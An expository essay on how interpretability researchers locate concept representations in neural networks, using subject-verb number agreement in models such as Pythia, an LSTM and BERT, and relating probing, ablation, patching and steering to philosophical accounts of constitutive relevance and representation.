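# At What Level Does a Neural Network Represent a Concept?

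## What does it mean to say that a network represents a concept?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Many of its findings take the form "this part of the network represents that concept". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Dog" and "plural" are both concepts in this sense. It is often unclear from such findings exactly what is supposed to represent the concept.

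One example is the claim that a language model represents the subject of a sentence as plural. A language model is a network that has learned to predict words in text. Keeping track of plurals helps it predict English, because a present-tense verb has to agree with its subject. After "The farmers near the clerk", the right continuation is "know", not "knows". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "clerk", would get this wrong. *Under the Hood* (2018) explains that to get it right, a model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, store that information across the words in between, and work out which noun goes with which verb.

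Someone who says that a network represents a plural subject could mean that a single neuron, a pattern across many neurons, a chain of connected components, or the whole model represents it. Experiments can distinguish between these four claims.

### Inside a language model

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies how Pythia-70m, a small public model, handles plurals. Pythia-70m is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and replaces each token with a list of 512 numbers. Six layers then update these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to a running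 total for the token, called the residual stream. Finally, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is".

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They change with every sentence, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. The activations are arranged in lists, and a neuron, or unit, is a single position in one of these lists.

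A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mix of neurons, with a set amount of each added or subtracted. A single neuron is the special case where the mix contains only that neuron. Researchers turned to directions because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

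A feature is a direction, or some other pattern in the activations, that researchers take to stand for one property. Barez and colleagues require that its strength predict the presence of the concept and also make a difference to the related behaviour. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

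h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with nearly all of the z's equal to zero.

Training reduces the squared difference between h and this reconstruction, and a rule such as "keep only the 32 largest z's" limits the number of terms in the sum. In almost every component of Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in the activations. Autoencoders for an untrained copy of Pythia did about as well, so a good reconstruction does not establish that the network uses the directions on the list.

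A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out the computation behind some behaviour. The components can be features, attention heads (the units that run in parallel within an attention layer) or whole MLPs. Researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph, with arrows showing how information flows between components.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To probe for plural subjects, researchers record the activations on a few thousand sentences, train the classifier to separate singular subjects from plural ones, and test it on new sentences. Success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

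The other tools change something inside the network and measure the result. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) expresses the result as an indirect effect, which is some measure of the output when the internal value is normal minus the same measure when the experimenter has set that value to something else. For plurals, the measure could be the difference between the probabilities of "are" and "is".

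Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If a neuron encodes that the subject is plural, ablating it should make "The farmers near the clerk knows" more likely.

An interchange intervention, or activation patching, replaces one of a network's internal values with the value from a different input. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) runs a model on "The doctor near the cars" but sets a single neuron to the value it would have had for "The doctors near the cars". If that neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, a plural verb should become more likely.

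Steering adds or amplifies a feature to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher might greatly amplify a supposed plural feature while the network processes "The organization" and check whether "have" becomes more likely than "has". Unlike an interchange, steering can give the feature a value that the network never reaches on real text.

Setting a feature's value by hand can mislead us about how the network uses that feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that feature 4:mlp:961 (layer 4, MLP, number 961) strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". In ordinary runs, however, its value depended on whether "dog", not "man", was singular or plural. They concluded that Pythia does not use the feature at all for agreement with the main subject in such sentences.

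### One claim, four predictions

Suppose first that the claim is about one neuron. Ablating that neuron should ruin agreement with plural subjects but not with singular ones, and ablating other neurons should do little. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found something close to this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They zeroed, one at a time, the 1,300 units of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent, about what guessing would give. With singular subjects, it fell by less than ten points. Zeroing unit 988 mainly hurt accuracy with singular subjects instead.

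Even in that network, a probe could still decode the subject's number from units other than 776 and 988 for a few words, until the next noun arrived and they encoded that noun's number instead. The researchers also thought that 776 and 988 mattered only over longer distances, since zeroing either one did little harm when subject and verb were adjacent. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) disputes this because, by its method of tracing influence, the same two units are the only important ones for adjacent words too.

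*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) extended the ablations to twenty Italian models. Removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy on plural agreement across a singular noun to chance, and removing more made the models predict singular verbs most of the time. The effects vary more among newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablations of the top one per cent of syntax-responsive units in seven large language models. Average accuracy dropped by 20.91 per cent in one model and by 0.76 per cent in another. Different kinds of agreement also shared units, so a unit that matters for plural subjects may have a more general function.

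If the claim is about a direction, no single neuron has to matter. What should flip the verb is a change along the direction, whichever neurons it runs through. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this on BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. They used probes to find up to eight directions b₁, …, b₈ that separate singular from plural subjects, and then replaced each activation h with

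h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈),

where each λ is the distance that h extends along the corresponding direction. With α = 1 the number information disappears, and accuracy should fall to that of a coin toss. With α = 2 the activation flips to its mirror image, and the model should reliably produce the *wrong* verb, which is a much more demanding prediction. The strongest results came with α = 5, well past the mirror image: in layer 8, 91.7 per cent correct verbs turned into 84.6 per cent incorrect ones. The edit was also selective. Applied to words other than nouns and verbs, it did not harm the model's predictions, whereas edits along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8.

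By layer 8, words other than the subject also carried the subject's number, so when Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's own activation there, accuracy fell no further than 57.5 per cent. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a direction may steer a concept without being the only structure in the network that carries it.

For a circuit, the prediction concerns a route. A change at the start should alter the components further along, and the verb with them. Solinsky and Pakhomov took sentences like "The man that the dog bites" and paired each one with a copy whose subject was plural. They then swapped the value of one feature on the subject noun (0:mlp:134) between the two, and measured how far a later feature moved towards its value in the other sentence:

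strength = (value after the swap − original value) / (value in the other sentence − original value).

Giving plural sentences the value from singular sentences closed 75 per cent of the gap between the two in 5:attn:966, a feature on the last word that promotes plural verbs.

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced more than one route from the subject to the last word. One is direct. Another stops at the word right after the subject and involves a plural-verb feature that then appears on every word of the following clause. This explains errors in sentences such as "The lawyers that the minister …", where the next verb should agree with "minister" but the plural feature from "lawyers" has carried over into the clause. When they removed that feature from the last word, the singular verb became more likely. We would have no reason to expect errors in these sentences in particular from a claim about one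 direction.

The routes also handle singular and plural differently. Pythia produces singular verbs by default, and plural nouns affect the verb mainly by suppressing that default. Pythia had no "singular noun" feature for most of the sentence types, and the larger models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b had almost none either.

It is hard to say where in this circuit "the *subject* is plural" is represented. The MLP in layer 0 works before attention has moved any information between words, so 0:mlp:134 depends only on the noun and cannot distinguish a subject from any other plural noun. The feature 5:attn:966 promotes plural verbs. Something between the two, presumably attention, has to pick out the subject, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found no feature that does. In a head that carried 56 per cent of the effect, ablating a single feature cut the effect by more than half for 11.04 per cent of the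 features, about the same as for random directions (11.62 per cent). Perhaps the whole path through the circuit represents "the subject is plural", and no single feature along it does.

If the claim is about the whole model, the evidence is behaviour across many sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts a success only when the model gives the right verb the higher probability in both versions of a sentence, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows" and "The farmers near the clerk know", so a model that always favours the plural would fail. A failed search for a plural neuron or direction would not refute this claim, since the model might keep track of number in a way nobody has looked for. Success does not show how the model chooses the verb, because a shortcut that Lakretz and colleagues mention, copying the number of the first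 noun in the sentence, would also earn good scores on many such tests.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. The printed word "dogs" is a vehicle, and its content is dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" for both a direction in a network's activations and what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Using "feature" only for the vehicle and "property" for the content is less confusing.

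One content can have several vehicles. Pythia has separate plural features at successive stages of processing, and some pairs behave so similarly that Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect their autoencoders split one feature in two. Researchers can also find a vehicle and get its content wrong. One of Pythia's plural features responds mostly to nouns for people and organisations, such as "women" and "employees", and another to many nouns for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". Both affect the verb, but "plural noun" is too broad a description of either.

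"Representation" is ambiguous too. In machine learning it often means any pattern of activations. By that standard a network represents whatever it processes, and the claim about plural subjects could hardly be false. Williams and colleagues use the philosophical sense, in which a representation is a state whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and, by doing so, to drive appropriate behaviour.

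In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features that mark plural nouns than features that change the verb when altered. A probe could detect the plural from any of the plural-marking features. Those that don't affect the verb do not represent the plural in the stricter sense, at least for the purpose of agreement, though they may have other functions. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to meet the stricter standard.

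### Three things called "level"

Disputes about such claims often turn into disputes about the right "level", and the word has at least three meanings here.

One sense of "level" concerns parts and wholes. In *Levels*, the philosopher Craver defines one activity as being at a lower level of mechanism than another if and only if the first is a component of the second, meaning a part in space and time that is relevant to what the whole does. He has proposed experimental tests for relevance elsewhere. His example is a rat that learns its way through a maze. One component of the learning is the hippocampus's forming a map of the maze. Changes in synapses help to explain the map, and receptors on the cells contribute to those changes. In Pythia, the activity of 0:mlp:134 is likewise a component of the circuit's activity, which is a component of the model's production of plural verbs.

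Levels of mechanism are local to a single mechanism. Craver thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is at a higher level than a part of the kidney, and the same goes for comparing a feature in Pythia with a direction in BERT. These levels are also different from a network's layers. Layer 5 comes after layer 0 in processing, but neither is part of the other.

David Marr, who studied vision, introduced a different set of levels in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers what physically carries out those steps. In subject-verb agreement, the computation is to match the verb to the subject's number, because English requires it. The algorithm might be to mark plural nouns, copy the mark to the end of the sentence and suppress the default verb there. The implementation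 consists of activations and weights, and ultimately of chips. Craver stresses that all three levels describe the same system. Moving from the computation to the algorithm therefore does not mean studying a smaller part of it.

We can also ask whether a property belongs to a part or to the whole system. This question is easy to confuse with that of part-whole levels, but locating a mechanism does not answer it. A whole can do things that its parts cannot. Craver points out that two crossed toothpicks can work as a lever, while neither can do so alone. Something can also be true of a part but not of the whole. Solinsky and Pakhomov are willing to give a feature like 0:mlp:134 a meaning, in the sense that certain words cause it and it causes certain verbs. But they deny that the model's language refers to people, places or things it has encountered, because the model has no body or sense organs.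 These two views are consistent, even if one may doubt the second.

A statement about plurals can therefore be high on one scale and low on another:

| Statement | What it describes | Marr's level | Where the property belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:mlp:134 flags plural nouns because verbs have to agree | One feature | Computational | Part |
| The LSTM keeps track of a plural subject by holding a value in unit 776 | One unit | Algorithmic | System |
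| The route from subject to verb consists of matrix multiplications and additions | A circuit | Implementational | Part |
| Pythia matches verbs to their subjects | The whole model | Computational | System |

The complaint that an explanation is "too low-level" could thus mean that it covers too small a part, that it describes the machinery but not its purpose, or that it concerns a component when the question was about the model. The first two complaints need separate remedies. Tracing more of the circuit answers the first, and a better account of what unit 776 is for answers the second.

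## When does a part help explain what the whole system does?

After Lakretz and colleagues removed unit 776, their LSTM could no longer match verbs to plural subjects when a singular noun came between them. This suggests that the unit helps explain agreement. But the model would also fail without the step that turns its final activations into probabilities, which is not specific to plurals. Neuroscientists have the same problem. A rat without a heart cannot find its way through a maze, but the heart does not explain how the rat navigates. Philosophers of neuroscience have tried to work out which experiments can distinguish the parts that help explain an ability from those that do not.

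### Analysing a capacity

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that we explain a system's capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities and their organisation. An assembly line can build a car even if no worker can build one alone, because each worker has a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity under such an analysis. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Only the pumping helps explain how the body transports oxygen, so pumping is the heart's function in that explanation.

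In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend a similar procedure for neural networks. Researchers break a behaviour into sub-functions and look for the part of the network that carries out each one. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier that can detect curves. In its early layers, filters for simple edges feed into detectors for lines and rudimentary curves, which feed into full curve detectors. The arrangement has about 50,000 parameters. To check the analysis, one of the researchers rebuilt it by setting the weights by hand, and the new version responded to images much as the original did.

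An analysis can describe steps that would produce a behaviour without describing the steps the system actually takes. For example, "copy the number of the first noun" and "find the subject and copy its number" both give the right verb in many sentences. Researchers therefore also have to show that something in the network carries out the proposed steps. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, distinguishes dividing a system by the roles its parts play from dividing it by its physical structure. In networks the two divisions often don't match because, as Williams and colleagues point out, neurons and attention heads frequently don't correspond to any clear role. The candidate part may instead be a direction or a group of features, and we need to test whether it contributes to the capacity.

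### Mutual manipulability

Craver proposed such a test in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He calls the relation he is after constitutive relevance. It holds between a part's activity and a system's activity when the part belongs to the mechanism for what the system does. Write X for the part and φ for its activity, S for the system and ψ for the system's activity. X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

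1. X is a part of S;
2. some intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone taps its head. If silencing the neuron ALML stops the worm from reversing, and tapping the worm to make it reverse causes ALML to fire, then ALML's firing is relevant to the reversal.

Craver's matching rule for irrelevance is that a part's activity is irrelevant to the system's activity if changing either one never changes the other. If changes carry over in only one direction, it remains open whether the part is relevant.

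A part can only be relevant to a particular activity of the system. A worm has mechanisms for reversing, feeding and so on, but no mechanism of the worm as such. Likewise, unit 776 could be relevant to agreement across an intervening noun but not to agreement between neighbouring words. For a related reason, Williams and colleagues stress that mechanistic explanation requires behavioural data. Until we know which sentences a model handles correctly, we don't know what its parts are supposed to help explain.

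Craver uses his test to exclude mere correlates. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform a cognitive task, which is why brain scans are informative. But preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent someone from performing the task, so Craver concludes that the blood flow is not part of the mechanism. This goes beyond his official rule, which leaves the question open when manipulation works in only one direction, as it does here, since starting the task changes the blood flow. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, take examples like this one to show that Craver needs mutual manipulability to be necessary for relevance as well as sufficient. Craver maintains that he has only offered a sufficient condition.

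Solinsky and Pakhomov found features in Pythia that mark plural nouns but have no effect on the verb. If mutual manipulability is necessary for a part to belong to a mechanism, these features are not part of the mechanism for agreement. If it is only sufficient, they could still be part of it.

### Why no one can intervene on the whole alone

Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. To find out whether A affects B, we have to change A in a way that could affect B only through A. Woodward calls such a change an ideal intervention. For example, to test whether barometer readings cause storms, we have to move the needle by hand, because lowering the air pressure would change the reading and the weather separately.

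Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that condition 3 asks for an ideal intervention that cannot exist:

1. The system's activity depends on the activities of its parts, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.
2. Anything that changes the system's activity therefore also changes some part's activity.
3. This could happen in three ways. The intervention could change the whole, which then changes the part. It could change the part, which then changes the whole. Or it could change each of them by a separate route.
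4. If the whole changes the part or the part changes the whole, a thing and its own part are cause and effect. Most philosophers in this debate, Craver included, reject that, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect.
5. Only separate routes remain. But an ideal intervention on the whole may reach the part only through the whole, so this intervention is not ideal.

They illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of a release of potassium ions in certain cells, a drop in the cells' pressure and a collapse of their tissue. Touching the leaf causes both the folding and the potassium release, but it doesn't cause the release by first causing the folding. If relevance requires mutual manipulability, then the potassium is irrelevant to the folding, and no part of anything is ever relevant to what the whole does.

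The argument does not count against condition 2, because a part can change while the whole carries on as before, so a clean intervention on a part is possible. One could also reject step 4, as the philosopher Bert Leuridan does, and accept that wholes and their parts cause each other. But this implies causal loops in which both effects happen at the same moment, which few have been willing to accept.

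An intervention is fat-handed if it affects its outcome by more than one route. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, treats fat-handedness as a sign of constitutive relevance rather than a defect. According to Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Romero requires that every intervention on the system's activity also affects at least one component, and that every intervention on a component also affects the system's activity. Baumgartner and Gebharter keep only the requirement about interventions on the system and add it to a loosened version of mutual manipulability. Their account fits networks better, because a feature can usually shift a little without changing which verb is more likely.

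Interpretability researchers also face a more ordinary kind of fat-handedness. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) describes how hard it is to damage a model's representation of one property while damaging others as little as possible. An edit meant to remove "plural" might also remove some of what the model encodes about people. Better tools can reduce this problem, but no tool could change a whole without changing its parts.

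### Matched interlevel experiments

Researchers intervene on a model's production of plural verbs by changing the sentence. When they replace "farmer" with "farmers", features in the early layers change, then later features, and finally the verb. They don't change the agreement itself and then check how the features change.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) answers the objection by describing experiments on worms in much the same way. It treats the system's activity as a process with a starting condition, ψ-in (for the worm, the tap), and an end condition, ψ-out (the backward movement). An experimenter who taps the worm intervenes on the start of the process, and ALML comes later in it. No step requires a whole to cause changes in its own parts. Craver and Bechtel (2007) had already argued that apparent causation between levels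 combines ordinary causation within a level with a part-whole relation.

The revised test, called matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions. Together they are sufficient for X's φ-ing to be relevant:

- **Inhibition.** Start the process while preventing or reducing X's activity. The end condition changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation.** Activate X directly. The end condition occurs.
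- **Observation.** Start the process in the normal way. When the end condition occurs, X is active too.
- **Matching.** The activity that the experimenter inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity observed in the normal process, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

The matching condition is new, and two examples show why the test needs it. Suppose ALML fires in bursts when a hair touches the worm, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving ALML with a steady 80 pulses per second. ALML is "activated" both times, but in different firing patterns. Or suppose an experimenter stimulates ALML so strongly that the neuron dies. Touching the worm raises the firing rate, and a high enough firing rate kills the neuron, yet touching the worm with a hair never kills it. The two causal relations involve different ranges of the firing rate, so they don't form a causal chain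 from touch to death. Craver and colleagues admit they have no general account of "same kind" or of how much overlap is enough.

They consider a part relevant when its activity lies causally between ψ-in and ψ-out, meaning that the starting condition (ψ-in) contributes to the activity and the activity contributes to the end condition (ψ-out). They call this causal betweenness. These experiments are one source of evidence for it, and timing or anatomy could be others.

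### Two kidneys and a bicycle

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A person's two kidneys normally both regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates. The inhibition experiment therefore shows no effect unless the body is under strain, even though the removed kidney had been helping.

When researchers ablate one component of a network, others sometimes compensate. A null result from ablating a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature does nothing. Ablating the feature together with its suspected backups is more informative.

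The test misses a different kind of part, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without the bracket, pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle. But stimulating the bracket doesn't propel the bicycle, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it fails both the stimulation and the observation conditions. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because the process depends on its staying as it is.

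Pythia's default preference for singular verbs may come from a part that stays constant across sentences. If so, comparing recordings from singular and plural subjects would not reveal that part, even though singular agreement depends on it.

### What the revised test gives up

Baumgartner and Casini object that matched interlevel experiments can never show that a part is irrelevant, because a candidate that fails one of the conditions may still be relevant. Blood flow fails the inhibition condition, but so does a single kidney, and the test can't distinguish them. Craver originally wanted to judge explanations by whether they include all and only the relevant components, but a sufficient condition for relevance can't show which components to exclude. If someone publishes a circuit that includes a useless attention head, the test gives us no grounds for removing it.

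They see a further problem with the bicycle example. If a stable background condition such as the bracket can be a component, then gravity and road friction seem to qualify too. Craver's 2007 version would have excluded gravity and friction because they are not parts of the bicycle. But the 2021 version dropped the requirement that X be a part of S, on the grounds that S is just the collection of things involved in the process.

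Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they call No De-Coupling, which turns the original objection into a definition. If nobody can change the whole without changing some of its parts, we can look for the parts of which this is true. An activity is relevant to ψ if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** The activities in the set are parts of ψ in space and time.
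- **Coupling.** Every cause of ψ under consideration also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** Removing any member would break the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes of ψ we take into account.

Researchers would try touch, heat and anything else that makes the mimosa's leaves fold, and check whether each also affects the cells in question. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe the reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. If the folding and the cells merely shared some causes, we should eventually find something that affects the folding alone. If we never do, the best explanation is that the folding consists in what the cells do.

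Under this theory, both kidneys are relevant, because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. The bracket is not, because pedalling moves the bicycle without affecting the bracket. Unlike the four experiments, the theory can in principle show that a part is irrelevant, but only after a long search, because a part in one set that fails might still belong to another that passes.

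To apply the theory to Pythia, researchers would propose a set of features and then look for anything that changes the verb without changing any of them. Some sets would pass this test too easily. For example, one direction in the model's final output directly sets how much more likely "are" is than "is". Nothing can change that preference without changing the activation along this direction, so the direction meets the coupling condition on its own. It probably belongs to the mechanism for agreement, but it would also respond when the subject is "you", and finding it tells us little about how Pythia keeps track of plurals.

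In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that the 2021 test replaces constitution with causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. She uses classic experiments on the action potential, a neuron's electrical pulse, to argue that experiments meeting the four conditions establish mediation and need no further interpretation in terms of parts and wholes. Baumgartner and Casini agree that the test turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, but consider this a failure. Şerban doesn't think this change harms research on mechanisms, whose success she attributes to careful methods for studying causal structure at several scales.

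Interpretability loses little if Şerban is right. The indirect effects that Mueller and colleagues describe already measure mediation, and "the subject's number affects the verb partly through this feature" is a substantial claim. But mediation doesn't settle which level to credit, because the subject's number also affects the verb through the layer that contains the feature and through the entire residual stream.

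### Applying the test to a network

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that the interventionist methods of neuroscience can carry over to language models, despite major differences between brains and networks. Networks are much easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can record every activation, set any of them to an exact value and run the same sentence again. Craver and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, so what follows is an interpretation of their conditions. The process to be explained begins with a sentence that has a plural subject and ends with a higher probability for the plural verb. The candidate part is a supposed plural feature.

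| Condition | Network experiment |
|---|---|
| Inhibition | Ablate the feature in sentences with plural subjects. Plural verbs should become less likely. |
| Stimulation | Steer with the feature in sentences with singular subjects. Plural verbs should become more likely. |
| Observation | Record activations on ordinary sentences. The feature should be active after plural subjects when the model gets the verb right. |
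| Matching | Ablate and steer at the same layer and word as in the recordings, using values that occur on ordinary sentences. |

Neither recording nor probing alone can distinguish a working part from a correlate like blood flow. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which researchers trained a probe to predict grammatical number from an LSTM's activations, then used the probe to adjust those activations as the model ran. This made the model's agreement more accurate, which adjusting a mere correlate could not have done.

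Ablation alone cannot distinguish a part that carries information about the subject from one that merely has to be in place, like the bicycle's bracket. Comparing singular and plural subjects helps, because removing unit 776 did far more damage with plural ones, which is hard to explain if the unit only keeps the model running. Ablation can also miss a part's role when another part can do the same job.

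Steering alone shows that a feature *can* affect the verb, but not that it does so when the model reads ordinary text. Pythia's feature 4:mlp:961 passed the stimulation test for agreement with the main subject but failed the observation test, because in ordinary runs it followed the wrong noun.

Combining recording with steering can still mislead if the steering values don't match the recorded ones. Researchers often steer with very large values, as when Anthropic set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models to ten times its highest recorded activation. Such values may affect the output in ways that ordinary values don't. The same concern applies to Hao and Linzen's edits to BERT, which worked best at α = 5. Unless BERT's activations vary that much on ordinary sentences, the results at α = 2 are better evidence of how the model normally works.

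Ablation can violate matching too. Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value it never has on real sentences. A fairer test of whether the neuron carries grammatical number would be to set it to its typical value for singular subjects.

Besides staying within the normal range, an experimenter needs to steer the same activity they recorded. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that BERT encodes grammatical number in different subspaces for nouns and verbs. A researcher who records the noun direction and steers with the verb direction has studied two activities, even if "plural" is a good label for both.

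An interchange intervention can cover several conditions at once. *CausalGym* (2024), a set of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing interpretability methods, uses such swaps between minimally different sentences. Putting the value from a plural sentence into a singular one is a form of stimulation. The reverse swap is a form of inhibition. Because each value comes from a real sentence, it automatically lies in the component's natural range, although it may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the network's activations. *CausalGym* measures the effect as a log odds-ratio. For a swap from a plural sentence into a singular one, this is

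log [ (p(knows) / p(know)) × (p′(know) / p′(knows)) ],

where p is a probability before the swap and p′ a probability after it. The result is zero if the swap changes nothing and grows as the model moves towards the plural verb. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) uses swaps between singular and plural subjects at every layer and word position of GPT-2 models, which is a systematic way to find candidate parts.

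The observation condition also requires that the end condition occur, so researchers should study runs in which the model succeeds. In a task about facts such as which continent Paris is in, *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, discards the questions the model gets wrong before testing which activations carry the answer. Its Llama model answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly and its Gemma model 70.5 per cent.

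A candidate part can meet every condition and still be much too large. If researchers swap the whole residual stream between two sentences at some layer, for every word, the model will continue exactly as if it had read the other sentence. The residual stream therefore passes inhibition, stimulation, observation and matching, but we learn almost nothing about where the model represents number. To support a claim about a single feature, researchers must also show that the feature produces the effect without the rest of the layer. The minimality condition in No De-Coupling addresses this, but matched interlevel experiments have no equivalent.

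A candidate can also pass all four tests without ever passing information from the subject to the verb. Baumgartner and Casini construct an abstract example in which an input can affect an output through either of two parts, and a background condition has three settings:

- In setting 1, the part under test is always on, whatever the input, and the output needs it. Inhibiting it stops the output.
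- In setting 2, the input has no effect on the part, but the output occurs whenever the part is on. Stimulating it produces the output.
- In setting 3, the input turns the part on, but the output depends only on the other part. Observation finds the tested part active as the output occurs.

Every part is either on or off, so the values also match. But the input does not affect the output *through* the part under test in any setting.

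In a language model, the background settings could be types of sentence. Suppose researchers ablate a feature in sentences with relative clauses, steer with it in short sentences, and record it in sentences with prepositional phrases. The feature might pass all three tests and still never carry grammatical number from subject to verb. The researchers should at least run all three experiments on the same sentences.

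Baumgartner and Casini also recommend a more direct test, in which researchers change the input but hold the other route at the value it would have had without the change. For agreement, researchers would give the model a plural subject but keep every component outside the proposed route at its value for the singular subject. If the plural verb still becomes more likely, the route carries the subject's number. Running this test in a brain requires knowing what the other routes are, but in a network researchers can freeze everything outside the proposed route without knowing which of it matters.

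## What must be shown before an internal state counts as a representation?

A part can pass every test for belonging to a mechanism without obviously representing anything. Philosophers often discuss James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. Holding the arms still stops the governor from controlling the speed, and lifting them by hand slows the engine, so the arms are clearly part of the mechanism. It is much less clear that their angle represents the engine's speed, and Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that it doesn't.

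The same doubt applies to neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the loose use of "representation" in machine learning turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing" theory, which has almost no content. Unit 776 matters to plural agreement in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM. That it represents the plural is a stronger claim, and we need to know what evidence would support it.

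### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives the most detailed proposal for language models. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that this is because it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Harding asks what would make this explanation true and which experiment could test it.

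In her setting, a system performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She cuts the system in two at the point she wants to study. The upstream part, or encoder, turns an input s into an activation h(s). The downstream part, or decoder, turns that activation into an output:

h(s) = Enc(s), output = Dec(h(s)).

In Pythia, h(s) could be the residual stream after layer 3 at the last word. The encoder is then everything up to that point, and the decoder is everything after it. A property Z has a set of labels, such as "singular" and "plural", and each input has a true label.

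Harding's candidate for the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, not any single activation. One message is uninformative to someone who doesn't know the code, and a code exists only across many messages. She suggests that the pattern represents Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about Z.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
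- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding applies the criteria only to a model's components, so they leave open what the model as a whole represents. She regards them as elements that most theories of representation share, though rival theories would spell them out differently. She doesn't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions, but she thinks language model researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

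### Information that nobody uses

Harding tests the first criterion with a probe. The activations h and the property Z share a certain amount of mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions) can never be lower than H(Z | h). A low loss on new inputs therefore guarantees that the activations are informative. If half of all subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. A failed probe shows much less, since a better one might have succeeded.

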